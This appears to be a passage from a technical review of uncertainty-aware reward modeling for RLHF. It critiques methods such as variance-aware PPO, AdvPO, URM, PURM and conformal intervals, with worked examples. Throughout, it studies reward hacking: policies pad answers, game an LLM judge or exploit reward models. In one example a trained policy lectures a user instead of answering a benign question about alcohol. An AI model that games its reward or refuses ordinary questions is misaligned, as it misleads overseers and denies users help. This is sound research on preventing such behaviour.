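A developer who is unhappy with a trained policy can usually go back to the starting one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore define risk as the probability that the trained policy earns no more true reward than the policy it started from. Unlike a penalty's coefficient, this probability does not depend on the units of the scores.

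In an experiment meant to show that the risk is real, ten reward models fine-tuned on the same preference data with the same settings gave widely varying scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. Some of this variation may be harmless, because the models' scores can have different zero points. Comparing how much each model's score differs between two answers would remove this part of the variation.

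Their theory assumes that the estimated reward R(y) of each response equals its true reward plus a normally distributed error. The errors average zero and are independent, and the variance σ²(y) is known for each response. For a single prompt, an ordinary limit on how far the policy may move is

Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² ≤ ε

and the variance-weighted limit is

Σ σ²(y) · (π(y) − π₀(y))² ≤ ε′

Under the weighted limit, changing the probability of a response with an uncertain score uses up more of the allowance. As long as no probability reaches zero, the policies with the highest estimated reward under the two limits change each response's probability in proportion to

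ordinary: R(y) − m

weighted: (R(y) − m_w) / σ²(y)

where m is the plain average of the estimated rewards, and m_w is their average with weights 1/σ²(y). Statisticians use the same weights to combine measurements of unequal precision.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the weighted policy is never more likely than the ordinary one to end up at or below the starting policy. An example with three responses shows why. Their true rewards r are 0, 1 and 2, and the standard deviations of the errors are 5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the worst response has by far the noisiest score. The chance of a loss is Φ(−S), where

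ordinary: S = Σ u² / √(Σ σ²u²)

weighted: S = √(Σ (r − r_w)² / σ²)

u is a response's true reward minus the plain average, and r_w is the average true reward weighted by 1/σ². The ordinary S is 2/5.02 = 0.40, which gives a 35% chance of a loss, while the weighted S is 1.45, which gives a 7% chance. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the weighted S is at least as large as the ordinary S for any rewards and variances.

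The paper's own example also has three responses, and the worst one has the least certain score. In 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, the ordinary policy did worse than a uniform starting policy 39% of the time, and the variance-aware policy did worse 0.15% of the time. The advantage depends on how unequal the variances are. In a larger simulation, variance-weighting cut the variance of the policy's true reward by a factor of 16 when the error variances ranged from 3 to 100, but only by a factor of 1.5 when they ranged from 3 to 10.

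Neither formula for S contains ε. As long as no probability reaches zero, moving half as far halves the size of a loss but does not change how likely the loss is. Multiplying every estimated variance by the same number also does not change the direction of the weighted policy's move. The guarantee therefore covers how to divide caution among responses, but not how much caution to apply overall.

The paper also states a bound that does depend on the size of the penalty. The penalty subtracts b standard deviations from the estimated gain of every possible change to the policy, which is meant to keep the highest penalized estimate from exceeding the highest true gain. For N prompt-response pairs, the paper states that this succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−N/b²). This expression decreases as b grows, even though a larger penalty can only make success more likely, so the bound cannot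 be right as printed.

Such a bound requires a large penalty. If every true reward is 0, no change brings a true gain, but some change will still look profitable after the penalty unless b² exceeds the sum of N squared standard normal errors, which averages N. With 1,000 responses, b has to be about 32, whereas a penalty of 1.6 standard deviations would give 95% confidence for a single change chosen in advance. A policy could hardly learn anything under a penalty large enough to protect against every possible error at once, so a practical method has to accept less protection.

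### From the guarantee to the training algorithm

The PPO version of the method replaces the squared changes with a log ratio. Ordinary training in this comparison maximizes the average of R − log(π/π₀), and variance-aware training maximizes the average of

R − σ² · log(π/π₀)

The response's variance replaces the KL weight. This has different consequences from the weighted limit, though the change looks small.

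The penalty is lowest at the starting policy when all responses have the same variance. If the variances differ, the policy can make the penalty negative by moving probability away from the uncertain responses, because the log ratio is negative for a response that becomes less likely, and a large σ² magnifies it. Take two responses with the same estimated reward, equal probabilities under the starting model, and variances of 1 and 10. The optimal policy gives the more certain one a probability of 79%. Multiplying the penalty by 100 would leave that probability unchanged, whereas strengthening an ordinary KL penalty normally pulls a policy back toward its starting point. A cautious developer may want some shift toward certainty, but the guarantee does not cover it.

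Banerjee and colleagues give the optimal policy as proportional to π₀ · exp(R/(βσ²)), where β is the overall weight of the charge. They compare the ratio of reward to variance with the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to judge returns against risk. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero leads to a slightly different result:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp((R(y) − c)/(βσ²(y)) − 1)

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response's own variance divides c, so c does not cancel as it would under an ordinary KL penalty. Without it, the policy depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. At β = 1, the published formula gives the more certain of the two responses a probability of 71% if both have a reward of 1, and 29% if both have a reward of −1. In the second case it favors uncertainty. The Sharpe ratio avoids this problem because it counts only the return above that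 of a risk-free investment, which does the job of c.

Zero points can also distort the variances. If differences between the ensemble members' zero points for a prompt add 10 to every response's variance, variances of 1 and 10 become 11 and 20, and the larger is then less than twice the smaller instead of ten times.

Errors that the ensemble members share are a more serious danger. If ten reward models all overrate padded answers by about the same amount, the variance might be 0.01, and the KL penalty for moving toward padding would be a hundredth of its ordinary size. Subtracting λσ² from the mean reward μ would not correct this error either, but it would leave the KL penalty at full strength. The variance-aware objective weakens the KL penalty on responses that the models agree on but score wrongly. A developer could avoid this by setting a minimum for σ².

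*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also trains a policy against an adversary, but without an ensemble.

### Eighty runs of each kind

Most experiments on reward uncertainty train one to three policies per method, too few to estimate the chance of a bad outcome. For each pairing of policy model and reward source, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-aware version. The policy models were small or old (GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B), which probably made so many runs feasible.

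For GPT-2, the reward was the mean score from ten reward models built on Gemma-2B, and σ² was the sample variance of their scores. With ten models, that variance has a relative standard error of about 47%. A separate public reward model based on Llama 3 served as the true reward.

The other two policy models received rewards from Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The researchers asked these three models to judge the aesthetic value of a text on behalf of a diverse population, and to return a range of scores between 1 and 100 that was wider where people would disagree more. They treated the reward as uniformly distributed over the range from a to b, with variance (b − a)²/12, and defined the midpoint as the true reward. The errors therefore average zero and have a known variance, much as the theory assumes. This part of the experiment shows how the algorithm behaves when its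 assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real reward models. It also treats disagreement among people as noise around a correct average.

The true rewards of the variance-aware policies consistently varied less from run to run than those of the ordinary policies, which supports the claim that the method makes training more predictable. This lower variation does not establish lower risk in the paper's sense, because risk also depends on the average gain. If a method's gains average 1 point with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of its policies end up below the starting point. If another method's gains average 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 34% do, although its results vary half as much.

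The variance-aware policies may also have varied less simply because training changed them less. A range from 40 to 60 has a variance of 33, so under the algorithm as written, the penalty for changing that response's probability is 33 times the ordinary one. An ordinary PPO run with a KL weight of 33 would also have produced very consistent results, because it would hardly have changed the policy. A fairer test would give the ordinary runs a KL weight equal to the average variance and count how many of the 80 policies of each kind finished below the starting policy.

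## Penalties based on a single reward model's uncertainty

Because ensembles take a lot of compute, several methods that need less estimate uncertainty from a single network. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that most studies of this kind adopt one estimate without evaluating it systematically. Some estimates measure uncertainty from gaps in the reward model's training data, while others measure how much the ratings vary. The argument given for a penalty doesn't always apply to the estimate the penalty uses.

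### Uncertainty from the last layer

A reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, e. Its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so the reward is r = wᵀe, where w is the list of weights. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* introduces AdvPO, a method that treats the embedding as reliable and the weights as uncertain, on the grounds that the network learned to produce embeddings from a vast amount of text but learned the weights only from the preference data.

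The uncertainty of a response's reward is

U = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = cI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum covers every chosen and rejected response in the preference data, I is the identity matrix, and c is a small constant that makes M invertible. A larger b gives a wider margin. Suppose an embedding has two features, and M is diagonal with entries 100 and 4 because the second feature was rare in the data. With b = 1, a response with one unit of the first feature has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1. One unit of the second feature gives √(1/4) = 0.5, and three units give 1.5. The estimate therefore grows as responses move in directions that the data hardly covered. It also takes little compute, because M⁻¹ stays the same throughout policy training.

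M does not depend on the labels, so U is the same whether annotators agree or split evenly on every pair. U therefore measures only model uncertainty. This fits the case for a penalty, since overoptimization comes largely from unfamiliar responses. But U does not reflect flaws that the embedding fails to represent or biases that all the annotators share.

M may also overestimate how much the reward model learned from the comparisons. Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between the two embeddings in a pair, while M counts each embedding separately. If both responses in every training pair end in a complete sentence, the comparisons don't show how much an unfinished ending should lower the reward, yet the weight of that feature still counts as well measured under M. The paper's proof that the true weights probably lie within the margin assumes an infinitely wide network, and in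 practice the researchers chose b² by trying 1, 5, 10 and 15. The probability that the margin contains the true weights is therefore unknown.

### One worst case for the whole policy

A penalty on each response's uncertainty assumes the worst about every response separately. AdvPO's imaginary adversary has to pick one set of weights for all of them, from the region around the estimated weights ŵ where (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ b². The policy then maximizes its reward under the worst weights in that region:

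maximize over π the minimum over w of E_π[wᵀe] − E_ref[wᵀe] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the average reward of a set of reference responses. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the references. Solving the inner problem gives a worst-case advantage over the references of

ŵᵀg − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

so the penalty depends on how far the policy's average response has moved.

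Suppose that the second feature in the earlier example measures humor, and that a policy makes half its responses one unit funnier than the references and half one unit more serious. A per-response penalty is 0.5 for each response. AdvPO's penalty is zero, because a reward model that overrates humor overrates the funnier half and underrates the more serious half by the same amount, so the average is still right. If the policy makes every response one unit funnier, both methods give a penalty of 0.5. By the triangle inequality, AdvPO's penalty never exceeds the average per-response penalty with the same b.

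The AdvPO paper concludes that its method is less pessimistic and therefore more effective. The inequality shows that it is less pessimistic, but this alone doesn't make it better, since a developer can make any penalty milder by lowering its coefficient. A stronger argument is that AdvPO reacts to steady drift in one direction, which is what exploiting a reward model usually looks like. But it protects only the average, so half of the policy's responses could be badly overrated without any penalty.

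The references remove an arbitrary zero point. Without them, g is the policy's average embedding, and the adversary can lower the total by reducing the weight of a feature that every response has, even though this doesn't change which response is better. With references, a feature that all responses share cancels out. The references also serve as a baseline. A policy whose average embedding matches theirs has a worst-case advantage of zero, and a positive value means that the policy beats the references under every set of weights in the region. Beating the references means more when they are good. The experiments with a gold model used the preferred responses in the dataset as references.

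In those experiments, which had 30% wrong labels and no KL penalty, the gold score fell under PPO but stayed high under AdvPO. The researchers then trained reward models on human preferences and compared policies with 7 billion parameters on 200 prompts from HH-RLHF and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, in both orders. If its two verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

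| Opponent | Dialogue, win–loss | Summaries, win–loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0%–20.0% | 75%–18% |
| PPO with references | 35.5%–25.0% | 55%–39% |
| AdvPO without references | 36.5%–30.5% | 74%–17% |
| Per-response penalty on U | 36.0%–24.5% | 67%–30% |
| Variance penalty, three 3B reward models | 43.0%–30.5% | 77%–20% |
| Penalty from five LoRA adapters | 65.5%–19.0% | 84%–16% |

On dialogue, AdvPO's lead over PPO is 62 wins to 40, which chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. Its lead over the version without references could easily be luck. The results for summaries are much stronger, but they suggest that the references helped at least as much as the pessimism. AdvPO beat its version without references by about as much as it beat plain PPO, and PPO with references came closest to matching it.

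That last result is odd because the references' average reward is a constant in ordinary PPO, so subtracting it cannot change which policy is best. The subtraction may have made training steadier by removing differences in reward between easy and hard prompts, or the two PPO runs may have differed by chance.

The researchers also chose the final policies by different rules. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, which favors overoptimized policies. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had stopped rising. Adding this requirement to PPO would show how much of AdvPO's benefit comes from the choice of checkpoint.

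### A predicted variance for each attribute

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, had the network predict its own spread. Their model, URM, learns from HelpSteer2's ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, and outputs a mean μ and standard deviation s for each. For a rating R, the loss is, up to a constant,

log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

which is lowest when s² equals the average squared error of the prediction. A response's uncertainty is the sum of its attributes' variances.

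Like QRM's quantiles, the predicted variance can come from differences between raters or from differences in quality that the embedding misses. Lou and colleagues describe it as aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from disagreement, though the public version of HelpSteer2 omits the responses annotators disagreed about most.

However, URM's developers also had it score answers to multiplications such as 21343 × 39414, to imitate unfamiliar input, and its variance was much higher than on HelpSteer2. A multiplication has one right answer, and the three answers printed in the paper are all correct, so informed raters would have no reason to disagree. The high variance must therefore reflect the model's own uncertainty. This helps detect unfamiliar responses, but, as with QRM, the training doesn't guarantee that variance will be higher on them. The survey by Zhang and colleagues contrasts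 URM with Bayesian reward models, which learn a distribution over the network's weights and so represent model uncertainty directly.

A second version of URM draws a random score from the predicted distribution and minimizes its squared error. The expected loss is (μ − R)² + s², which falls as s shrinks, whatever the ratings are. In practice s dropped to about 0.01. This version scored 92.9 on RewardBench, slightly above the 92.5 of the single-score model it started from. The version with meaningful variances scored 91.7, so URM's best benchmark result is not evidence that its uncertainty estimates are good.

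Lou and colleagues used the version with meaningful variances to train a policy with PPO, penalizing responses whose variance exceeded a threshold. With no threshold, the trained policy beat its starting model on 60.2% of prompts, as judged by GPT-4, which compared the responses in both orders. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all raised the win rate, with 50 raising it most. The lower two probably helped less because they left too few acceptable responses to learn from.

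They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reinforcement learning step. In each round, they created the pairs by using URM to rank the policy's responses to 8,000 prompts. Training on all the pairs eventually made the policy worse. Training on the half with the lowest uncertainty produced a better policy than did a reward model designed to suit it.

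Both experiments support the idea that URM's high-variance scores are poor training signals. Lou and colleagues argue that high uncertainty of either kind means the model can't give a reliable score. This is right for unfamiliar responses but not for contested ones, where a reward model might correctly predict that half the raters would give a 1 and half a 5. Filtering by total variance would remove contested topics from training along with the arithmetic. The experiments compare URM mainly with itself and don't track quality through a PPO run, so they don't show whether the threshold delays overoptimization or how it compares with an ensemble.

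### Uncertainty as overlap

The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, or PURM, by Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), learns a mean μ and standard deviation s for each response's reward from comparisons alone. The probability that response a beats response b is the average of σ(z), where z is normal with mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance s(a)² + s(b)². PURM is close to the mean-and-variance version of distributional preference learning and has approximately the same scale ambiguity.

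What is new is the penalty. Sun and colleagues argue that a wide distribution is not a problem if it lies far from all the others, since the ranking is then still clear. They measure how much two distributions overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

BC = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

The overlap between two score distributions is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they separate. A response's uncertainty u is the average overlap between its score distribution and those of responses the policy wrote earlier in training. Its reward is μ − λu, with λ = 10.

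The formula has some strange consequences. Suppose that the earlier responses all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| New response | Mean | Standard deviation | Overlap u | Mean − 10u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| Typical mean, uncertain | 0 | 5 | 0.62 | −6.2 |
| High | 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| High, uncertain | 4 | 3 | 0.52 | −1.2 |
| Low | −4 | 1 | 0.14 | −5.4 |

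The penalty favors the more certain of the two high-scoring responses, as intended. But it also favors the less certain of the two responses with typical means, and it ranks a clearly bad response above a typical one. The certain high-scoring response's lead over the typical response grows from 4 points to 12.6, so if the reward model overrates a response without predicting a wide spread, the penalty makes the error worse. Real scores vary more than in this example, which weakens these effects, but extreme scores will still tend to overlap least.

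Overlap measures how hard it is to tell a response's score from other scores, and both disagreement in the training labels and the model's ignorance can increase it. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels, the average overlap rose until half were reversed and then fell, as a measure of disagreement should. Even a model with a fixed standard deviation could show this pattern, because contradictory labels push all the means together. Overlap was also higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, which is what should happen if it reflects ignorance too.

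To test the penalty in PPO, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy on prompts from HH-RLHF, with reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's. The policy won 14.6% of these comparisons before training.

| Reward | Step with the highest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five reward models | 896 | 47.0% |
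| Minimum of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance of five | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

PURM improved for 50% longer than Bradley-Terry and reached a higher peak. It improved only slightly longer than the ensembles, probably peaking just one checkpoint later, since all the reported steps are multiples of 64. Without the penalty, PURM did about as well as Bradley-Terry, and with λ = 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Penalizing the standard deviation worked less well than penalizing overlap, so the overlap term contributes something, though perhaps not by measuring uncertainty. It also increases the differences between high scores and typical ones, which could itself speed up learning.

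The responses show one form of overoptimization. When asked how much alcohol is safe to drink per day, the Bradley-Terry policy lectured the user on why the question was inappropriate. The PURM policy gave a better answer, discussing health risks and recommended limits.

The win rates are harder to trust. A small policy that beats GPT-4o more than half the time has probably learned what the judge rates highly. The judge was also instructed not to penalize long or truncated responses, so it could easily have missed padding, one of the most common ways to exploit a reward model.

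### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

None of these estimates comes with a tested guarantee of how often the true score falls within its range. Conformal prediction provides one by using a model's past errors to build an interval around its next prediction. Suppose a reward model scores 19 held-out responses with known ratings, and the 18th-smallest error is 0.8 points. The interval for a new response is then its predicted score plus or minus 0.8. If the new response comes from the same source as the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20, so the interval contains the true rating at least 90% of the time. This holds even for an inaccurate model, though its interval will be wide.

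Pan and colleagues use predicted quantiles to let the uncertainty vary between responses, which a fixed margin would not do. The quantiles divide the range of possible ratings into bins that should be equally probable. For each held-out response, they take the narrowest run of one bin, then of two neighboring bins, and so on, and count how many bins it takes to include the actual rating. They then choose the count that is enough for 90% of these responses. With ten bins, accurate quantiles would need nine, and an overconfident model might need all ten. Every new response gets the same number of bins, but the bins are wider for some responses than for others.

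The width then enters group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Like RLOO, GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Pan and colleagues change the advantage of response i to

S / (S + vᵢ) · (rᵢ − m) / √S

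where m is the mean reward, vᵢ is the noise variance implied by the interval's width, and S is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance. They compute the noise's standard deviation as the interval's width divided by 1.645. A 90% interval of a normal distribution spans twice that many standard deviations, so the method makes the noise look twice as large as it is.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief and practical tip. Of four responses, a concise, useful one scores 8, and a long one padded with bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The mean score is 9, so GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three, the padded answer's advantage drops to 0.40, but the useful answer's also drops, to −0.22. The policy learns to avoid the useful answer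 slightly more than before, because the unreliable 20 still counts fully in the mean.

The reweighting also never changes an advantage's sign, so the policy still learns to favor the padded answer, but more slowly. A true penalty could have ranked that answer below the others. Because the reweighting shrinks negative advantages too, it discourages a low-scoring response less when the score is uncertain.

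Pan and colleagues justify the weights by treating each reward as a true value plus measurement noise. But the widths come from ratings, so they also grow where raters disagree and no single true value exists. This does less harm with weights than with a penalty, because weights make the policy learn less from contested responses, whereas a penalty favors the judgments of people who dislike them.

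According to the abstract, the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments do not include training a policy. They test only rating prediction on three datasets, where the method had the lowest errors on the half of responses it was most certain about.

### Coverage under a changing policy

The 90% guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new response with any of the held-out ones would not change their joint distribution. Policy training breaks this condition because it is meant to change the responses the policy produces.

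Suppose that 1% of the held-out responses are padded, and that the intervals contain the true rating for half of the padded responses and 90.4% of the rest. Overall coverage is 90%, as promised. If training raises the padded share to 80%, coverage falls to

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90.4% = 58%

although the reward model and its intervals have not changed.

Selecting responses by their scores can break the guarantee even if no new kinds of response appear. Suppose that 5% of responses are so overrated that their true reward lies below the interval, and that these always get the highest scores. A system that picks the best of 20 responses will then pick an overrated one whenever the sample contains one, which happens 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of the time. Its intervals would therefore contain the true reward for at most about 36% of the chosen responses.

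Pan and colleagues also prove the stronger result that coverage approaches 90% for almost every individual response as the held-out set grows. The exceptions are rare under the distribution of the held-out responses, but a policy can produce them more often. The proof also assumes that the quantile estimates become accurate and that each response's ratings have a single peak, which rules out responses that people either love or hate.

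One of the baselines in the paper, weighted conformal prediction, corrects for a known shift by giving more weight to held-out responses that the new source would produce more often. These weights are easy to calculate for language models, because a policy can compute the probability of any response. But the correction fails when the policy moves far from the model that produced the held-out responses. If they came from the starting model and the policy is now 10 nats away, 20,000 of them would be worth less than one response from the policy. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make their intervals unreliable, and propose recalibrating during training, which would require fresh ratings of the policy's latest responses.

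Those ratings don't have to come from people. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most comparisons and sends the uncertain ones to a slower language model that reasons before judging. This makes sense when the reward model is uncertain because it lacks information that the judge has. If it is uncertain because people want different things, a stronger judge can only add another opinion.

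## Whether uncertainty estimates track reward model error

An uncertainty penalty helps only if the scores it lowers are overestimates more often than the other scores are. Few studies test this directly. Most evaluate an uncertainty estimate by the quality of the policy trained with it, but a stronger KL penalty or a more accurate mean score could also improve the policy.

Suppose ten prompts each have a useful answer, with a true quality of 1, and a padded one, with a true quality of 0. Two reward models give identical scores of 1 to every useful answer, 0 to eight of the padded answers and 2 to the other two. Both therefore rank the answers correctly on eight prompts. Each model also reports a variance of 4 for two answers and 0 for the rest, and the developer subtracts half of each answer's variance from its score.

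| Reward model | Answers with high variance | Correct without penalty | Correct with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The two overrated padded answers | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| B | Two useful answers that it ranked correctly | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The penalty lowers the scores of Model A's two overrated answers from 2 to 0, which corrects both mistakes. It lowers the scores of two of Model B's useful answers from 1 to −1, which adds two mistakes without correcting the existing ones.

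More generally, let e be the error in a response's score, positive when the score is too high, and let v be the reported uncertainty. Subtracting λv leaves an error of e − λv, whose variance is

Var(e) − 2λ · Cov(e, v) + λ² · Var(v)

The best λ is Cov(e, v)/Var(v), which reduces the error variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between e and v. The reduction is 9% when ρ is 0.3 and 49% when ρ is 0.7. If ρ is zero or negative, any penalty increases the error variance.

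Most published tests measure whether uncertain scores have larger errors in either direction. Uncertain scores at the top of a ranking should still be treated with caution. Suppose true quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and two responses both score 2, one with noise variance 0.25 and the other with noise variance 1. Their expected true qualities are 2/1.25 = 1.6 and 2/2 = 1. If both had scored −2, the noisier one would have the higher expected quality.

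### An early test on summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles through active learning, in which a model selects the examples that people label. If an ensemble's uncertainty estimates track its error, labels for the examples it is most uncertain about should improve it more than labels for random ones.

The ensemble members all started from one small pretrained language model. Each got a new random output layer and a different random half of the human comparisons between summaries. To choose each new example to train on, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one on which the members' predictions varied most. After 4,096 labels, training on these examples did not make the model significantly more accurate than training on randomly chosen ones. Two other selection methods also did not significantly beat random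 choice. One of them picked the pair with a predicted preference closest to 50%, which probably wastes labels on pairs that split people evenly, where another vote teaches the model little.

Overall, the ensemble was well calibrated, with predicted probabilities that roughly matched how often people chose each summary. But a model can be well calibrated without separating model uncertainty, which is needed for active learning, from uncertainty that comes from disagreement among people.

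To test the estimates, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on new labels drawn from those probabilities. For each pair, they measured error as the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, and uncertainty as the variance of the ensemble members' predictions. The Spearman correlation between the two, which compares rank orders, ranged from about 0.25 with three members to at most 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving conclude that the estimates explain at most 13% of the variation in error. They suspect that members fine-tuned from a single pretrained model are too similar, and suggest pretraining several models instead.

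The correlation is weak, but even a perfect estimate might not do much better. Suppose that prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for half of the predictions and 2 for the other half. An estimate that gets every standard deviation right would have a Spearman correlation of only 0.35 with the size of the errors, because a prediction with a large standard deviation can still be close to the truth by chance. The highest possible correlation depends on how much the true uncertainty varies between pairs, which the experiment did not establish.

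Some of the weakness comes from the ensemble, since the correlation rose as members were added. A variance estimated from three normally distributed scores has a relative standard error of 100%, compared with 22% for 42 scores. The failure of active learning also suggests that the estimates are poor, though random choice may be hard to beat on a narrow task like summarization. In a 2026 pilot, Afrin and Shihab used disagreement to choose training pairs for DPO, but three runs were too few to show whether this helped.

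### Confident and right, confident and wrong

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate model uncertainty:

| Method | Where the spread comes from |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks that read the embedding from one frozen language model |
| Ensemble of adapters | Eight LoRA adapters, each with its own output layer |
| Dropout | One model trained with DPO, run 20 times with random parts of its last embedding switched off |
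| Bayesian linear head | The range of last-layer weights that fit the comparisons, calculated for a frozen language model |

The Bayesian head's estimate resembles AdvPO's, but it builds its matrix from the difference between the two embeddings in each pair, so it avoids overcounting the features they share.

Each method gives each response an interval, which is its score plus or minus a multiple of the score's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. This test can be too strict, because the intervals of two similar responses may overlap even though their order is certain, if the reward model overrates both by the same unknown amount.

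The study's ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes. With a for accuracy, and C⁺ and C⁻ for the shares of all pairs that are confident and right or confident and wrong, it is

C⁺ / (a + 0.2 · (1 − a)) − C⁻ / ((1 − a) + 0.2 · a)

Here is how it rates four imaginary reward models that are all 80% accurate:

| Uncertainty estimate | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
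|---|---|---|---|
| Usually high on mistakes | 60% | 2% | 0.66 |
| Unrelated to mistakes | 49.6% | 12.4% | 0.25 |
| Always zero | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |
| So high that all intervals overlap | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The first two models are confident equally often, on 62% of pairs, but only the first one's uncertainty helps to identify mistakes.

*RewardUQ* also measures calibration. For predicted probabilities, it sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies. For upper and lower bounds, it counts only how far the observed frequency falls outside them. If responses with an upper bound of 70% win 75% of the time, the error is 5 percentage points, but if they win 60% of the time, it is zero. Very wide intervals therefore have perfect bound calibration, so the ranking score is also needed.

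The researchers built reward models on general Qwen 3 networks with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 networks already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods need more compute, so the researchers tested them only up to 4 billion parameters. After tuning the settings on one preference dataset, they trained on three and tested all the models on RewardBench.

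The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. Both methods keep the language model frozen, and both did much better when they started from a Skywork model. When they started from a general Qwen network, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the network's features during training.

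Larger models usually scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The methods differed little in calibration at 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, where bound errors stayed below 0.01. At 32 billion, bound error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on a general network, possibly because of overfitting.

The researchers conclude that model size and initialization matter most, and that most earlier work could have done better by starting from a network tuned for reward modeling. This is sensible advice for building a reward model but weaker evidence about uncertainty, because the ranking score also rises with accuracy. A model that always reports zero uncertainty scores 0.40 at 80% accuracy and 0.62 at 90%. If the 0.2 in the formula were replaced with zero, such a model would score 0 at any accuracy, so comparing models on that version would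 better isolate the value of the uncertainty estimates.

*RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out policy training, arguing that PPO and DPO bring in other influences and that finding good uncertainty estimates in isolation gives later work a firmer basis than expensive full training runs. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the responses in RewardBench did not come from policies trained against these reward models, so the best method on this test may not be the best one during training.

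### Easy responses and unfamiliar ones

Pan and colleagues measured the errors of several methods on the half of responses where each method's estimated uncertainty was lowest. On HelpSteer, an ensemble had a mean squared error of 0.433 on this half, 29% below the 0.611 of a standard reward model on a random half. The reduction is partly due to the ratings in the ensemble's half varying less, which makes them easier to predict. As a share of the variance in ratings, the error fell only from 64% to 60%. Pan and colleagues' quantile method lowered it to 46%, a more convincing improvement, though this figure still depends on both the quality of the uncertainty estimates and the accuracy of the predictions. Comparing each method's errors on its lowest-uncertainty and highest-uncertainty halves would separate the two.

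Sun and colleagues instead tested whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar material. They found that the five reward models in an ensemble disagreed about as much on ordinary chat as on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese, and they count this as a failure of the ensemble. It would be a failure if the ensemble made more errors on the unfamiliar material, but the test did not measure errors. On RewardBench, the same ensemble's mean score ranked 96.4% of reasoning pairs and 96.1% of chat pairs correctly, but only 50.2% of pairs in a harder chat category. If its uncertainty tracks error, it should therefore be highest on difficult chat, even though chat is familiar material.

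### Errors after optimization

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports the most direct test during policy training. The study sampled responses every 10 steps of PPO and recorded their proxy scores, gold scores and uncertainties. On both dialogue and summaries, the uncertainty estimated from the reward model's last layer rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. Disagreement among three smaller reward models followed the gap less closely and did not rise steadily with it on summaries, but using five models did not solve the problem.

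The last-layer estimate can therefore signal that a policy is drifting into overrated responses. But anything that grows during training, such as response length, could also rise with the gap. Justifying a penalty on individual responses requires stronger evidence, namely that among responses to the same prompt at the same training step, the more uncertain ones are more overrated.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed, and measured how the models' disagreement on individual responses correlated with a gold score. For responses from the starting policy, there was almost no correlation (−0.05). They then trained an adversary to write responses that the first model scored highly and the second scored low, and for these the correlation was −0.70. They conclude that disagreement is useful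 for finding adversarial responses, but that penalizing it throughout policy training may add noise.

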